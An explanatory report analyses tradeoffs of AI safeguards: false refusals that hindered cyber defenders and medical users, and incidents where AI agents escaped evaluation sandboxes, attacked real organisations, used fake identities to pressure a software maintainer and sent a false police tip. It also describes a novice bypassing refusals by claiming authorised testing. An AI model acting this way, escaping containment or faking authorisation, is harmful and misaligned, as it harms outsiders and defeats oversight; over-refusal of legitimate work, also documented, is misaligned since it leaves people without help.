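Estimates of a rule's health benefits are uncertain. Under President Biden, EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, Newsday reports. Figures that begin with "up to" can mislead if the agency does not also give the low end. The usual remedy is to publish a range. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the benefits of a rule that costs $22.6 million a year exceed its cost if it prevents three deaths a year. Readers could judge whether that is likely from even a wide range of estimated deaths prevented, but not from a figure in tons of pollution.

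*EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules* reports that an EPA spokesperson told Gizmodo the agency still considers health effects. Revesz called ignoring them "anathema to the very mission of EPA". In Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, researchers object that the agency will now put a number only on the cost of compliance. The change also affects rules aimed at fine particles, so it excludes the value of reducing the target risk as well as the value of ancillary benefits.

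Other parts of the government did not become equally cautious. The Department of Transportation claimed that weaker fuel economy standards would save 1,900 lives. EPA's analysis of the turbine rule gives no value for the lives that cleaner air would save, although the evidence that fine particles kill people is much stronger than the evidence that cheaper cars will save lives.

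## Do AI refusals leave defenders without help in a cyberattack?

AI developers try to stop criminals from using their models to break into computer systems. Their *safeguards* include training a model to refuse some requests and adding separate filters that block requests or answers. The target risk is that a model helps an attacker. The countervailing risk is a *false refusal*, in which the model or its filter blocks a legitimate request, such as one from a person trying to stop an attack. Both risks can lead to a more damaging break-in for the owners of computer systems, so this is a risk offset in Graham and Wiener's scheme.

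Refusals obstructed defenders during at least two real intrusions in 2026. Nobody has shown that the refusals made either intrusion worse, partly because both victims found a model that would help. A victim with less expertise might not have found one.

### Why does defence look like attack?

Defenders work with the same material as attackers. An investigator has to read an intruder's commands and take apart the malware to find out what happened. She may also need to run *exploit code*, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, against her own system to check that the flaw has been fixed. An explanation of how a piece of malware survives a restart can help someone remove it or write better malware.

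OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking GPT-5.5 to write exploit code for a publicly known flaw in web software. Under the ordinary safeguards, the model declines and offers a safer alternative, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has verified the user as a defender, the model writes the code. The two requests are identical, so only information about the user can justify the different answers.

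The danger of attackers using AI is real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos in 3 of 10, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. OpenAI (2026) cites later tests by the institute as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are getting better at sustaining long, complicated operations.

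Attackers also pose as defenders. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a novice who used AI coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. He met objections ten times in more than 1,000 sessions and got past them by claiming to be running an authorised security test. There is no sign that he made any money. A Reuters report carried by CNA says such deceptions have made AI companies wary of loosening the safeguards that security professionals complain about.

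### The investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026 an intruder got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread to several groups of internal servers. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. (They turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test.)

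Investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to hosted models, which run on the developer's computers behind its filters (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

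The team switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model* made by the Chinese company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers, outside the developer's filters. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to the technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the model also helped them decipher most of the agents' encrypted code. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

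The harm from the refusals was the time the team lost before switching models, which Hugging Face did not report. The days saved reflect the benefit of using AI at all. The company had already begun containing the attack when OpenAI contacted it, and nothing suggests that the refusals let the intruder take more. But for a victim with no other model to use, the refusals could have turned hours of work into days. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to avoid this delay because open models are its business.

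The company therefore has a commercial interest in the story. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The disclosure is more restrained, advising defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack and saying that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

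David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went much further, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That follows only if GLM-5.2 would help an attacker about as much as the restricted models would, and its success at reading logs doesn't show this. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Reuters more narrowly that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards restrict them while attackers can still get capable models. The size of that disadvantage depends on how closely open-weight models match the restricted ones.

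A second case followed in October, when intruders attacked OpenCode, an open-source AI coding tool, for 48 straight hours. *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a summary of Axios's reporting by the Korean broadcaster SBS, relays an account from OpenCode's co-creator Dax Raad. He said the hosted models helped at first but began to refuse when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to a version of OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. It is unclear from Raad's account how much time the team lost. A refusal halfway through may be more disruptive than one at the start, because by then the team is relying on the tool.

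### How often do models refuse defenders?

The best available count of refusals comes from researchers at the AI company Scale AI. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The rate also varied by task.

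| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (making its settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The last row seems to conflict with the Hugging Face case, where the blocked work was log analysis. The likely reason is that Hugging Face's logs contained large amounts of working attack code, while a student's question about a log might not. Newer safeguards may also be stricter.

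The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. More surprisingly, students who mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, got more refusals (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. When the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and tried again, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be luck, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt and the researchers retried only prompts that had been refused.

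The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation, so the most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for those prompts, is weak evidence.

A claim of authorisation is unreliable because anyone can type one. The novice who broke into 14 companies made the same claim as the students. But the claim should count against a request only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and the study cannot show whether they do.

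All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The refusal count is also uncertain, because software identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 responses, the software labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled only 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds.

That may not be true of the overall rate. The software and the readers agreed on 80% of the sample, which means that about 35 of the 100 responses the software flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about five refusals among the other 100. Missed refusals matter more in the full set, where the software flagged only a small share of the responses. If the same error rates apply there, about 189 of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals, and the software missed about 105 others. The total would still be close to 12%,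 but many of the responses counted as refusals in the comparisons would be misclassified.

The study counts every refusal as a mistake because every prompt came from an approved competition. But in one published example, a student asks for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a person who knew nothing about the student might also hesitate to help.

The study doesn't show that refusals made any team easier to attack. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but reported no result. Students could reword a refused request or do the work themselves. Alex Levinson, one of the researchers, said in an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) that safeguards had been getting in the way, though "not all of the time". An automated defender might do worse than a student, because it may not be able to rephrase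 a refused request and could leave a system exposed.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026 models. Newer models may judge context better, but their developers have also added filters as the models became more capable. Anthropic tells ordinary users that its filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing, but that code review and sorting security alerts remain available. Reuters reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, so a defender might get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which a count of refusals could miss.

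### Judge the request or the person?

Better criteria for judging requests could reduce false refusals. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that current rules rely too much on banned topics and stated intentions. They propose weighing how much an answer contributes to an attack, the danger of that attack and the technical difficulty of the task against how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Under such a rule, a model should usually help reconstruct an attack from its logs, because the attack has already happened and the victim badly needs the answer. Requests for exploit code for a new flaw are harder to judge, because the same code can test a repair or break into a system.

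The other approach is to verify the person. OpenAI started a programme for this in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and offers two levels of access, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

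| Programme and level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |
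| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | None published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | None published |

If the checks work, verified access is a risk-superior option, because it gives defenders more help without giving attackers more. It works best for people who apply before they need it. The recorded activity at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, and OpenAI admitted the company to its programme only after the attack. The attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours, which is Anthropic's target for its fastest decision. Some decisions come sooner. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved within three hours, under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme. But that is one case, and approval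 seemed to favour people with published work.

Even approved defenders face limits. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or any version of Astra, OpenAI's flagship, so an incident responder with Blue access must choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less. Both companies warn that some legitimate requests will still fail.

Anthropic's programme excludes people on its free plan. A security firm that works for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week more, so a small business that hires outside investigators depends on those investigators having applied in time. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data, which could deter an investigator whose logs contain passwords or patients' records.

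Verification creates a countervailing risk, since a thief who takes over a verified account gets the less restricted model. The OpenCode intruders stole some customers' API keys, the codes that let software use an AI service on the customer's account, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. To make such theft less useful, Anthropic's rules for Defense Access require customers to replace their keys every seven days, and ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key. Tightening these requirements moves along the risk protection frontier, because it keeps out more thieves but also more defenders.

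Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a Cloud Security Alliance report on the Hugging Face attack, doubts that verification is enough. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation where he was once chief of research. He advises security teams to choose and test an open-weight model before an attack. This advice suits a technology company better than a school or a small hospital, which may have neither the computers to run a large model nor anyone to test it.

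## Do AI refusals withhold useful medical help?

AI developers restrict medical answers because a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might give bad advice to a patient or a person in crisis. The safeguards against each of these two target risks produce their own false refusals. When a weapons filter blocks a question about cancer, it causes a risk transformation, because a sick person loses help so that other people are safer from attack. A refusal meant to protect a patient from bad advice is closer to a risk offset, since the same patient may be worse off with no advice.

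In the summer of 2026, weapons filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withheld a lot of ordinary medical help from users. Other models rarely refuse medical questions, and some answer dangerous ones too readily.

### A filter that blocked almost all of biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic chose a very broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

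Medicine and weapons research overlap, which makes a precise filter hard to build. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's filter therefore has a safety margin, so it also blocks questions that are very probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

A blocked question can still get an answer. Anthropic's system is designed to pass it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. The company calls this a *fallback*. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 during its first four days. It passed 243 of them (48.6%) to the older model, including 88.9% of questions about cancer and 68.0% of those about infectious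 disease, but none about treatment. Of the questions containing the word "survive", 95% triggered the fallback. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 redirected questions.

Adiniaev and colleagues note that Anthropic had said the safeguard would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures could be right. Most sessions are not about health, so the average over all users can be low even if the rate is very high for people who ask about cancer. But the 500 questions were the first in alphabetical order, not a random sample, so the rate for health questions in general could be higher or lower.

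### Exam questions and rare diseases

Some users got no answer at all. In the July preprint *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) sent eight sets of medical questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 through the interface that outside developers use to connect their software to a model. These are the results for the four written sets.

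| Question set | What it contains | Refused by Fable 5 | Refused by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 17.4% | 0–0.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist exam questions | 12.4% | 0–0.3% |
| RareBench | Symptoms of patients with rare diseases | 99.4% | 0% |

Fable 5 also refused 41.5% of questions about images of diseased tissue. The older models answered nearly every question, though Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions about one set of scans.

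Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. All three other models got 215 of those 258 right, so difficulty does not explain the refusals. Opus 4.8 could have answered at least 179 of the 222 correctly, and users would have lost little if a working fallback had passed the refused questions to it. But in all 1,945 refusals across the study, the interface listed Fable 5 as the model and showed no sign of a fallback. This may be because Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, while outside developers have to set up the switch themselves.

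Most of the refusals on MedQA were for basic science questions. Questions from the first, preclinical stage of the licensing exam made up 92.3% of the refusals but 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. This pattern is consistent with a filter that reacts to biological mechanisms, whatever the purpose of the question.

RareBench comes closest to a doctor's real problem. The model receives a list of symptoms and has to suggest ten diagnoses. Opus 4.8 included the right disease 56.8% of the time, so a diagnostic tool that relied on Fable 5 alone would have given doctors no diagnoses in many cases where an older model could help. Okonkwo and colleagues resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases without the original prompt's statement that the model was assisting a specialist physician, and Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again. Some of the other 104 may have avoided refusal by chance, since the researchers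 ran each prompt only once.

Their explanation of the rare-disease refusals contains a mistake. They report that the refusal rate under the original prompt depended on the type of disease, from 99.7% in a collection where inherited metabolic disorders were common to 48.8% in one where many patients had adult autoimmune diseases. But the refusals in that breakdown add up to 1,011 out of 1,115 cases, which is the total for the reworded prompt. Fable 5 refused almost every case under the original prompt, so the type of disease can only help explain which cases it answered after the rewording.

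The study involved no patients, and exam questions are a poor guide to what doctors ask at work. It also used no *system prompt*, the instructions that a hospital or app maker would normally give a model. Such instructions might have lowered the refusal rate, although rewording the question barely did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* supports the basic finding, reporting that the testing company Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

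### Did later releases fix it?

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a retrained filter, which it says reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. If the same reduction applied to the questions above, the fallback rate for common health questions would fall from 48.6% to about 7%, and the refusal rate on MedQA would fall from 17.4% to about 3%. None of the studies cited here repeated either test after the change. The actual improvement for patients could be larger, because everyday health questions were among those Anthropic was trying to let through.

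Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out that Anthropic loosened the filter around the time scientists used AI to design working viruses, a result that shows why the company kept those limits.

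Anthropic claims in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the next version further reduces false positives. An Anthropic help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. These are the company's own assessments, and neither page gives a rate for medical questions.

Anthropic also has a programme that gives verified life scientists a less restrictive filter on some models, much like its programme for security workers. It has announced another programme, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology abilities of its Mythos 5.1 model. These programmes could help researchers without helping most attackers, but patients will still depend on the accuracy of the ordinary filter.

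How much harm the original filter did depends on what it is compared with. People with medical questions could already use Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 came out, so a fallback to it gave them about the same help as before. Releasing Fable 5 with the broad filter therefore did them little harm compared with delaying the release, and it gave everyone else a better model sooner. For two months, though, the filter withheld better answers that a more precise one would have allowed. Developers whose software depended on Fable 5 and had no backup were worse off under either comparison.

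### How general is the problem?

*HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, found very few refusals in models from OpenAI and Google. Each model responded 3,600 times to open-ended medical questions. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash never. Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so its average again understates the problem for speakers of those languages, though even in Zulu the rate was only 2%. The refusal test included no Claude models and counted only replies that explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

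*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 invented conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), and the other 18 models refused none. Fable 5's three refusals all concerned Alzheimer's and similar diseases, including their biological mechanisms, which suggests that the biology filter caused them.

Opus 5's refusals are harder to explain. It returned an empty reply to a 35-year-old father with chest pains who asked whether he should see a doctor, and to a psychiatrist who wanted a template for a patient's notes. It did the same to a user who wanted to stop an anxiety medicine immediately and thought it might be clonazepam. Stopping clonazepam abruptly can cause serious withdrawal symptoms, so even a one-sentence warning would have been safer.

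The evidence therefore points to a severe problem with one filter and a small problem elsewhere. Fable 5's refusal rates at launch are weak evidence about AI models in general. Even a low refusal rate can affect many people. If a service received a million health questions a day and refused 0.5% of them, 5,000 questions would go unanswered each day.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

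Counts of empty replies miss much of what people in distress experience as a refusal, such as a chatbot changing the subject or repeating a standard message about seeking professional help. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, included these responses in a survey of 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

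Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. Users and professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, but opinions varied so widely that the gap may be due to chance. Participants rated the immediate effects worse (3.49) than the long-term ones (4.07). The examples came mostly from news stories and online posts, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones.

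The interviews suggest why the same response can help one person and hurt another. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another was reluctant to call a crisis line because it might send the police to her home. When a third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice.

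The professionals generally preferred to send people to human care. But one warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Several wanted chatbots to ask more questions before refusing, as clinicians ask suicidal patients about their plans and access to means. If a model could do this reliably, asking first would be a risk-superior option, because the model could recognise more emergencies and interrupt fewer harmless conversations. But a longer conversation gives the model more chances to say something dangerous.

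None of the studies cited here measured patients' health after a refusal or tracked where they turned next. Tang and colleagues offer only anecdotes, in which one user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini and another felt afterward that nobody could help. The net effect of a refusal depends heavily on what people do next. It may help someone who then calls a doctor, but harm someone who gives up or finds a less careful chatbot.

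### Models that answer when they should refuse

A model can avoid every false refusal by refusing nothing, but it would then answer requests it should refuse. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested for this second error with 500 invented conversations about serious illness. In each one, a user describes a condition such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says he plans to treat it himself, and asks about medication. He then asks two follow-up questions, such as what the usual dose is or what to request at a pharmacy.

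The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had refused almost none of the exam questions in Okonkwo's study. In 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations, the model gave at least one answer they classed as unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. Most models evidently did not apply what the user had said at the start to a later question that sounded harmless.

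An AI model classified the answers, but it agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of those they checked. The definition of "unsafe" is more open to dispute. It covers any answer that helps the user carry out their plan, for example by naming a drug or a dose, even if the information is correct and comes with a warning to see a doctor. The study does not show how often such answers would injure anyone. Someone who cannot reach a doctor might be better off with a correct dose than with a guess.

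Reports of deaths have pushed companies and legislators towards stricter limits. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Illinois banned AI therapy the same month but still allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work.

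California took a narrower approach in October 2025 with SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to report on how they do this. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage companies to give standard responses that are easy to defend in court, like the ones some interviewees found dismissive. Companies will report how many referrals they made, but the law does not require them to find out whether anyone called.

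## What other risks have AI safeguards created, and how can the tradeoff be judged?

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards it needs. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during these tests. Poor containment caused most of the damage, so developers could prevent most of it without giving up the tests. Restrictions on models may also send users to models with fewer safeguards, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

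### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testers usually switch off the filters that ordinary users encounter, to find out what the model itself can do. The target risk is that a company releases a model without knowing how much it could help an attacker. The countervailing risk is that the model attacks someone during the test. This is a risk transfer, because the harm is of the same type but falls on people who had no part in the test.

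According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face began when the models got onto the internet through unknown flaws in an internal service. The company had tried to cut off their access. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into four accounts on four public services, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

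OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic disclosed in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company.

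Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised the company for taking about three months to notice the earliest incident then known.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

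Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents in October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The department's system flagged it as spam, and nobody acted on it.

### Was testing to blame, or poor containment?

Anthropic believes that its models' four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. In July the company mainly blamed the set-up, but in September it concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that their targets were real. Isolation would still have protected outsiders from models that behaved badly.

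OpenAI's case is more complicated, because no one can block an unknown flaw. But one of its teams had seen a model get unauthorised internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI was also not running its usual monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

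OpenAI's models first reached the internet during training, before the July tests began. A company that skipped safety tests would still have trained the models, so some of the danger would have existed without testing. But the attack depended on the test, because the models were looking for its answers.

AISI's incident comes closest to being a harm caused by testing itself. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do for them. Allowing access makes the test more realistic but also lets the model affect outsiders, which is a move along the risk protection frontier. AISI now plans to allow access only when testers can justify it, and to monitor tests as they run.

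OpenAI and Anthropic made similar changes. OpenAI paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and told staff to stop a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and resumed them under new rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers must keep models off the internet by default, check the isolation before each test and state what the model may attack. After discovering the incidents it disclosed in October, Anthropic extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. Some of the new monitors read the model's written reasoning, which will be less informative if training has taught the model to hide what it is doing.

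Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the attack. Removing impossible tasks is a risk-superior option because it makes the test safer without losing useful information, but removing difficult, solvable tasks would make it harder to measure the strongest models.

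### What would an untested release have risked?

Without tests, a developer would learn what a model can do from what its users did with it. Released products do have protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary set-up reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But developers need tests to know what their filters have to stop.

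Models can also differ greatly in ways a developer might not expect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Without a test, Anthropic would have had little reason to treat Mythos 5 differently.

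However, the tests did not reveal this early enough. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and selected customers had Mythos 5 before AISI's July test. The danger of releasing an untested model also cannot fully justify OpenAI's test, because the company never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the attack.

### Do restrictions send users to unguarded models?

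People who meet too many refusals may switch to open-weight models. As with other substitution effects, the harm depends on how many people switch and how much danger that adds. Hugging Face switched to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after other models refused to help, but we can't judge from one company how common this is.

Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that GLM-5.2 had rapidly climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a platform for developers. This is the closest thing to usage data, but the article gives no figures. Reuters also reported that the model costs less than its American rivals and nearly matches them at some tasks, so customers may have switched to save money.

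Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in this claim, as does Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and had recently raised about $4 billion by selling shares. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, agreed that American safeguards were giving competitors an opening, but he wanted companies to control access better rather than remove the safeguards.

A better test would follow users before and after a developer changes a filter. If refusals had driven biologists away, they should have started to return when Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, while programmers' habits should have stayed the same. None of the sources cited here reports such a comparison.

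The harm from switching models also depends on who switches. A security worker who uses an open-weight model to read logs endangers nobody, but a person in crisis may get worse advice from a model with fewer safeguards. A criminal who switches gets the help that the filter blocked, which cancels the filter's benefit in his case. His victims are no worse off than if the filter had never existed, unless the other model is more useful to him.

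### Restricted and delayed release

There is just as little evidence on restricted release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair security flaws. The countervailing risk is that organisations without access fail to repair flaws that the model could have found. Nobody appears to have counted how many break-ins the restriction prevented, or how many wider access would have prevented.

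In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The sudden loss of two leading models might have shown whether users move to open-weight ones. But GLM-5.2 came out the same month, so any rise in its use could be due to the suspension or to its own release.

Delaying a release helps most if defenders use the time. Suppose a three-month delay lets them repair flaws that would have led to 30 break-ins, but the model would have prevented eight break-ins a month if everyone had it. The delay prevents 30 break-ins but allows 24 that the model would have stopped. If defenders repair only half as many flaws, the delay prevents 15 and still allows 24. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar capabilities soon, so any head start may be short.

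### How many false refusals is one blocked attack worth?

A filter can be accurate and still block mostly legitimate requests. For example, a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

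The filter classifies about 95% of requests correctly, but it blocks 55.5 legitimate requests for every malicious one because legitimate requests are far more common. If only 100 of the million requests were malicious, it would block about 555 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

These ratios do not show whether the filter is too strict. That depends on how much harm each error does and on whether the people it blocks find help elsewhere:

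*Harm prevented = malicious requests blocked × share who find no help elsewhere × harm per malicious request*

*Harm caused = legitimate requests blocked × share who find no help elsewhere × harm per false refusal*

Suppose that answering a malicious request does $1,000 of harm on average.

| Harm per false refusal | Attackers who find no help elsewhere | Legitimate users who find no help elsewhere | Net benefit of the filter |
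|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | 100% | +$400,500 |
| $20 | 100% | 100% | −$99,000 |
| $10 | 50% | 100% | −$49,500 |
| $10 | 50% | 10% | +$400,050 |

Good open-weight models reduce both the harm the filter prevents and the harm it causes, because attackers and legitimate users can both switch to them. Counting only the attackers who switch makes the filter look useless, while counting only the legitimate users makes it look almost harmless.

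An average also may not reflect a rare disaster. If one of the 900 blocked requests would have led to an attack costing $100 million, the filter would be worthwhile even if every false refusal cost $2,000. This is the best argument for a broad filter against biological weapons. But the judgment then depends on a guess about an event that may never happen, and a developer can justify almost any filter by assuming a large enough disaster.

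### Reducing both errors

Better training can make a model less likely to confuse harmless requests with dangerous ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this on small open-weight models. Safety training usually includes examples that begin with a stock refusal and then explain the danger. A Llama model trained on such examples refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusals and kept the explanations, the model answered 71% of one set of harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, up from 39%. It still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test, but its compliance rose from 2% to 6% in another.

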